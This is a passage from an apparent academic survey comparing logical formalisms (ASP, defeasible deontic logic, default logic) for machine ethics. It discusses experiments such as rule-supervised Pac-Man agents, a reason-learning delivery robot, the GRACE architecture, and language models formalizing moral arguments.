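A rule that required both a false belief and exploited emotions would fit these cases equally well. The last two cases don't help to choose between the rules, because one reply has both features and the other has neither. The six cases therefore don't show whether it is unethical to tell a customer something false without exploiting the customer's emotions.

The underscore in `not_SupportEvidence` makes it an ordinary predicate, not default negation, so it is true only if someone supplies it as a fact. Besides `answer`, the learner can use only three predicates as conditions, and it can't use default negation, so the rules it learns are monotonic. If a verdict has to change, the learner rewrites the rule, much as Alchourrón wanted judges to do. This is odd, because Dyoub and colleagues chose ASP on the ground that ethical rules tolerate exceptions.

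In a preliminary experiment, Dyoub and colleagues ran ILED on a small set of stored examples. They gave no accuracy figures and left testing in a real chat for later.

Dyoub and colleagues (2020) argue that inductive logic programming suits ethics because it needs few examples and produces rules that people can read. A 2018 experiment provides some evidence for the second point. People couldn't learn a certain concept from the data by themselves but could apply the definition that a learning program had found, though the concept wasn't a moral one. The first point is true in a sense, but a learner with few examples has to choose among many rules that fit them.

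Earlier systems used the same technique for conflicts between duties. MedEthEx, from 2005, gives advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, from 2008, reminds patients to take their medication. Both learn when one action "supersedes" another, using measures of how far each satisfies or violates several prima facie duties. Ross refused to give a formula for weighing duties, and these systems get around that by inferring one from people's judgments about cases.

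### Pac-Man and two rival logics

The best-measured test of ASP in this field uses the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man eats pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Eating a larger pellet scares the ghosts for a while, and he can then eat them for points. A "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat either ghost, while a "vegetarian" one may eat only the orange ghost, which counts as cheese.

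The player is a reinforcement learning agent, so it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues added a supervisor that works out at each step which moves comply with the rules. The agent chooses among those, or takes the least bad move if none complies. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, one of the main alternatives to ASP for this kind of work.

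Defeasible logic writes an exception as a separate rule. For lying, one might write

r₁: lie ⇒ wrong
r₂: saves ⇝ ¬wrong

The first rule means that lies are usually wrong. The second is a "defeater", which can stop r₁ from applying but can't establish that the lie was all right, so it works like the `ab` rules for undercutting. To conclude that the lie was all right, one changes r₂ into an ordinary defeasible rule and declares it stronger than r₁. Roughly, a conclusion follows if some rule supports it and stronger rules defeat every rule against it. If two rules conflict and neither is stronger, neither conclusion follows, whereas an ASP program might give two answer sets.

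Hatschka and colleagues put their weak constraints in place of the defeasible logic and kept the rest of the 2021 software. They trained the agent on 250 games and tested the supervisor on 1,000. These are their results beside the published ones for defeasible logic:

| | Vegan, defeasible logic | Vegan, ASP | Vegetarian, defeasible logic | Vegetarian, ASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 90.7% | 91.2% | 94.0% | 90.6% |
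| Average score | 1,210 | 1,217 | 1,414 | 1,366 |
| Blue ghosts eaten per game | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Orange ghosts eaten per game | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.790 | 0.788 |
| Average running time (seconds) | 10.1 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |

The ASP agent was faster and ate fewer forbidden ghosts, but it won fewer games and scored less under the vegetarian rules. Hatschka and colleagues think their Pac-Man probably put avoiding the blue ghost ahead of winning, which would mean it was following the rules.

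If each supervisor played 1,000 games, a difference of half a percentage point in games won could easily be chance, though a difference of 3.4 points probably isn't. Vegan Pac-Man ate about 31 ghosts in 1,000 games under ASP and about 43 under defeasible logic, which could also be chance. Vegetarian Pac-Man ate about 1 blue ghost under ASP and about 10 under defeasible logic, which is a more convincing difference. The times depend on the computer as well as the logic, so comparing them is fair only if both supervisors ran on similar machines.

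Both supervisors worked well. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent that gave little weight to the vegan rule ate around two ghosts per game. Some of the remaining violations are hard to avoid. Pac-Man may reach a large pellet at the same time as a ghost coming from another direction and eat the pellet and then the ghost, or he may get trapped between two scared ghosts.

But the vegan and vegetarian rules don't have any exceptions. They are flat prohibitions, so the comparison doesn't test the feature that is supposed to recommend either logic. Hatschka and colleagues do test an exception in a third set of rules, which they call "weak vegan":

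1. Don't eat the blue ghost.
2. Don't eat the orange ghost, unless you have already eaten a ghost.
3. After eating a ghost, stop for one move.

With these rules, Pac-Man ate 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game, won 89.9% of games and took 6.7 seconds. The exception therefore didn't slow the solver down, but there are no figures for defeasible logic for comparison. The exception is also strange, because Pac-Man can get permission to eat the orange ghost by eating it once.

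Most of the programming had little to do with ethics. The solver can't directly use a rule against eating ghosts, because eating happens when two figures meet. Hatschka and colleagues instead forbade moves toward places where a scared ghost might be, depending on where it stood relative to Pac-Man. They note that even a simple obligation can need many weak constraints. A duty not to harm people would presumably need far more.

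Another rival is formal argumentation, which represents arguments and the attacks between them. For example, the argument that you did wrong because you lied may be attacked and defeated by the argument that the lie saved your friend. If someone then argues that your friend had already left the house, this attacks the second argument, and the first is accepted again. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon used a version of this method, in which arguments promote different values, for a dilemma about a group of diabetics. According to Dyoub and colleagues, Marek Sergot thought their representation didn't work well and wouldn't scale up, and he wrote an alternative in ASP. This is one expert's opinion of one example, and is much weaker evidence than the Pac-Man games.

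### Agents that learn reasons

The Pac-Man supervisor has fixed rules, but Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent that learns moral rules from feedback while it works. The agent uses Horty's default logic, not ASP.

The agent delivers packages in a simulated world with two shores and a narrow bridge. People walk around, and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall in too. The agent begins without any moral rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and why, and it adds a default such as

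person in water → rescue

If the new default conflicts with one the agent was following, the agent also learns which has priority. Separate neural networks learn how to deliver packages, how to rescue people, and which moves might push someone off the bridge. Dargasz trained the first two for 3,000 episodes each and the third on 30,000 randomly chosen positions. The agent then received feedback from the judge for 100 episodes.

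The agent learned both defaults and the priority between them. It waited when someone was ahead of it on the bridge, and it went to help when someone was in the water. It went ahead with the rescue even when it could reach the person only by risking a collision on the bridge, as the judge had taught it.

This does test the mechanism, but it is an easy test of the ethics because the judge was a program with the correct defaults and priority already written into it. The simulation also gave the agent the morally relevant facts, so the agent only had to recover a short theory that Dargasz had written in advance. The priority is also questionable, since it lets a robot knock one person into dangerous water on its way to saving another. Dargasz defends it only on the assumption that nobody can tell how long the swimmer will last or how likely a collision is to push the other person in.

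Dargasz also contributed to GRACE, a more general design that divides an AI agent into three modules (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*). The first module uses Horty's defaults to work out which types of action are permissible. The second, which can be almost any existing agent, chooses an action that serves its purpose. The third blocks that action if it isn't of a permissible type. A human adviser or committee corrects the defaults case by case.

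Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two defaults, to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the danger, and the assistant adds a default to report such dangers, which takes priority over the privacy default.

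The patient then sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The new default has priority over privacy but not over the patient's wishes, because his wishes were not at issue in the first case. The first module therefore permits either reporting the danger or leaving him alone, and the second module picks whichever better serves its goals. Jahn and colleagues imagine it choosing to report. But the adviser who corrected the first mistake would surely have wanted reporting to be required here too. An adviser might have to correct many such cases before the assistant was safe, and each mistake could be very serious.

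GRACE is still mainly a proposal. Jahn and colleagues point to two small implementations by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They plan to measure how much the moral module slows an agent down, how reliably the agent follows its rules, and whether the system can learn from real human advisers.

### Language models that write formulas

A therapy assistant or a chatbot has to translate ordinary sentences into formulas, and language models can now do some of that translation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) tests whether the choice of logic affects how well they do it. The study uses 103 short arguments, 47 of them about medical ethics. Each has premises, a conclusion, and an explanation linking the two. A language model translates all three into a logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows.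 If it doesn't, the prover reports the step that failed and the model revises the explanation, up to three times.

They compared four logics. Two were first-order logic and KD, also called standard deontic logic. The other two, DDLE and DDL_CJ, have conditional obligations. DDLE bases these on a ranking of possible worlds, while DDL_CJ separates what ought ideally to happen from what someone ought to do once a violation has occurred.

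OpenAI's GPT-4o found a valid explanation for these numbers of arguments:

| Kind of argument | Total | First-order logic | KD | DDLE | DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Default reasoning | 17 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Necessity, obligation and permission | 24 | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Medical ethics | 47 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |
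| All | 103 | 41 | 80 | 53 | 77 |

With GPT-4o, KD scored highest overall, at 77.67%, and first-order logic scored lowest, at 39.81%. With an early DeepSeek model, these two logics scored 76.70% and 42.72%. First-order logic scored highest on common-sense arguments with both models, but there were only ten of them. In medical ethics, first-order logic with GPT-4o succeeded on 6 of 47 arguments, compared with 39 for DDL_CJ.

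Farjami and colleagues attribute the gap to what is built into each logic. In KD, "you are obliged to submit the assignment" implies "you are permitted to submit the assignment". In first-order logic, the model has to write an axiom for this, and another for every other connection between reasons and duties. This explanation is plausible, but the prompts may also have contributed to the gap. The KD prompts let one letter stand for a whole action, such as stopping a car, while the first-order prompts had the model break sentences down into events and participants. Simpler formulas are probably easier to get right, whether or not they contain an obligation operator.

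All four logics are monotonic, so the experiment provides no evidence for using a non-monotonic one. It gives some support to building obligation into the logic, but a programmer can do that in a monotonic system too. Farjami and colleagues say they have yet to test default logics, argumentation and other non-monotonic logics.

One of the medical cases suggests how monotonic logics could handle default reasoning. A patient refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, but a high fever has left him severely confused. The intended explanation is that his confusion undercuts the refusal, as fraud undercuts a promise, so the only reason left is the reason to treat him. Using DDL_CJ, GPT-4o added a sentence to the effect that when a refusal isn't autonomous, the duty to provide the treatment takes precedence. It wrote this as a conditional obligation, and the proof succeeded. The other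 three logics failed on this case.

The language model had supplied a premise that settled the conflict, so the logic didn't have to withdraw anything. Now suppose we learn that the patient signed a refusal of this treatment last month, when he was well. The obligation to treat him still follows after we add this fact, and someone has to notice that the model's premise was too simple. None of the 103 arguments tests whether the system would detect this, because each comes with a fixed conclusion for the model to reach. A model that is allowed to add premises can also make a bad argument valid. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are studying what explains a moral decision, whatever the decision is.

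Much stronger models have since replaced both of the models tested, so the percentages are out of date. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes in first-order logic, and the gap between the logics might shrink, but all four would still be monotonic.

### A solver that checks dilemmas

A classical solver can also check whether a supposed moral dilemma is really a conflict. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, had a language model extract 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, almost half of them from *Les Misérables*. For each one, the model wrote a formula P for the situation and formulas D₁ and D₂ for two duties. The solver Z3 then checked three things:

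1. P and D₁ can both be true.
2. P and D₂ can both be true.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ can't all be true.

In a moral dilemma, you can fulfill either of two duties but not both. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed this test. A language model had made up 130 of the 185, and 101 of those passed. In 20 of the 29 that failed, you could fulfill both duties.

This filter is useful and needs only classical logic. But the case where you have promised to meet a friend and come across an accident on the way would also pass, although hardly anyone finds it difficult. The formulas treat every duty as absolute and can't express that one outweighs the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighted soft constraints, which would work much like the weak constraints of ASP. The solver also checks only the model's formulas, so it can't detect whether the model has misread the novel.

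They used the 156 dilemmas to train a small language model to argue about ethics. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for those it judged better argued. After training, reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas from another collection changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a misleading framing from the user 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%. Although Z3 had verified that the duties in the training dilemmas conflicted, nothing checked whether the model resolved those conflicts well.

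### Language models' own moral reasoning

A chatbot might not need moral rules written in logic if the language model behind it already reasons well about ethics. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that earlier tests made the models look worse than they are. The tests used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, free-form answers from three leading models covered only 68% to 72% of the points. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write such lists themselves, the lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the points and included many relevant ones that the philosophers had left out.

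This matters for ASP because a language model's output might include considerations that nobody listed, such as the distress of the woman with dementia whose nurse lies to her. A person could use a model to generate possible exceptions and then decide which to write down.

However, the measure may be too generous. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 85.7%, higher than one of the three leading models, and another language model marked the responses. A long enough list of considerations will also include most of those anyone else has thought of. Zhu and Lazar recognize that listing considerations is a different skill from organizing them into a sound answer, which is closer to what priorities and weak constraints are for.

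None of these studies compares an ASP program with a current language model's own moral judgment. A researcher could do so by giving both a description of a lie in ordinary English, recording their verdicts, and then adding who was at the door. The researcher would count how often each withdrew its verdict when it should, and how often it did so after an irrelevant detail was added, such as the color of the door. The ASP program would need the description translated into facts, most likely by a language model, so the researcher would also have to run the program on facts entered by a person to tell whether a mistake came from the translation or the program.
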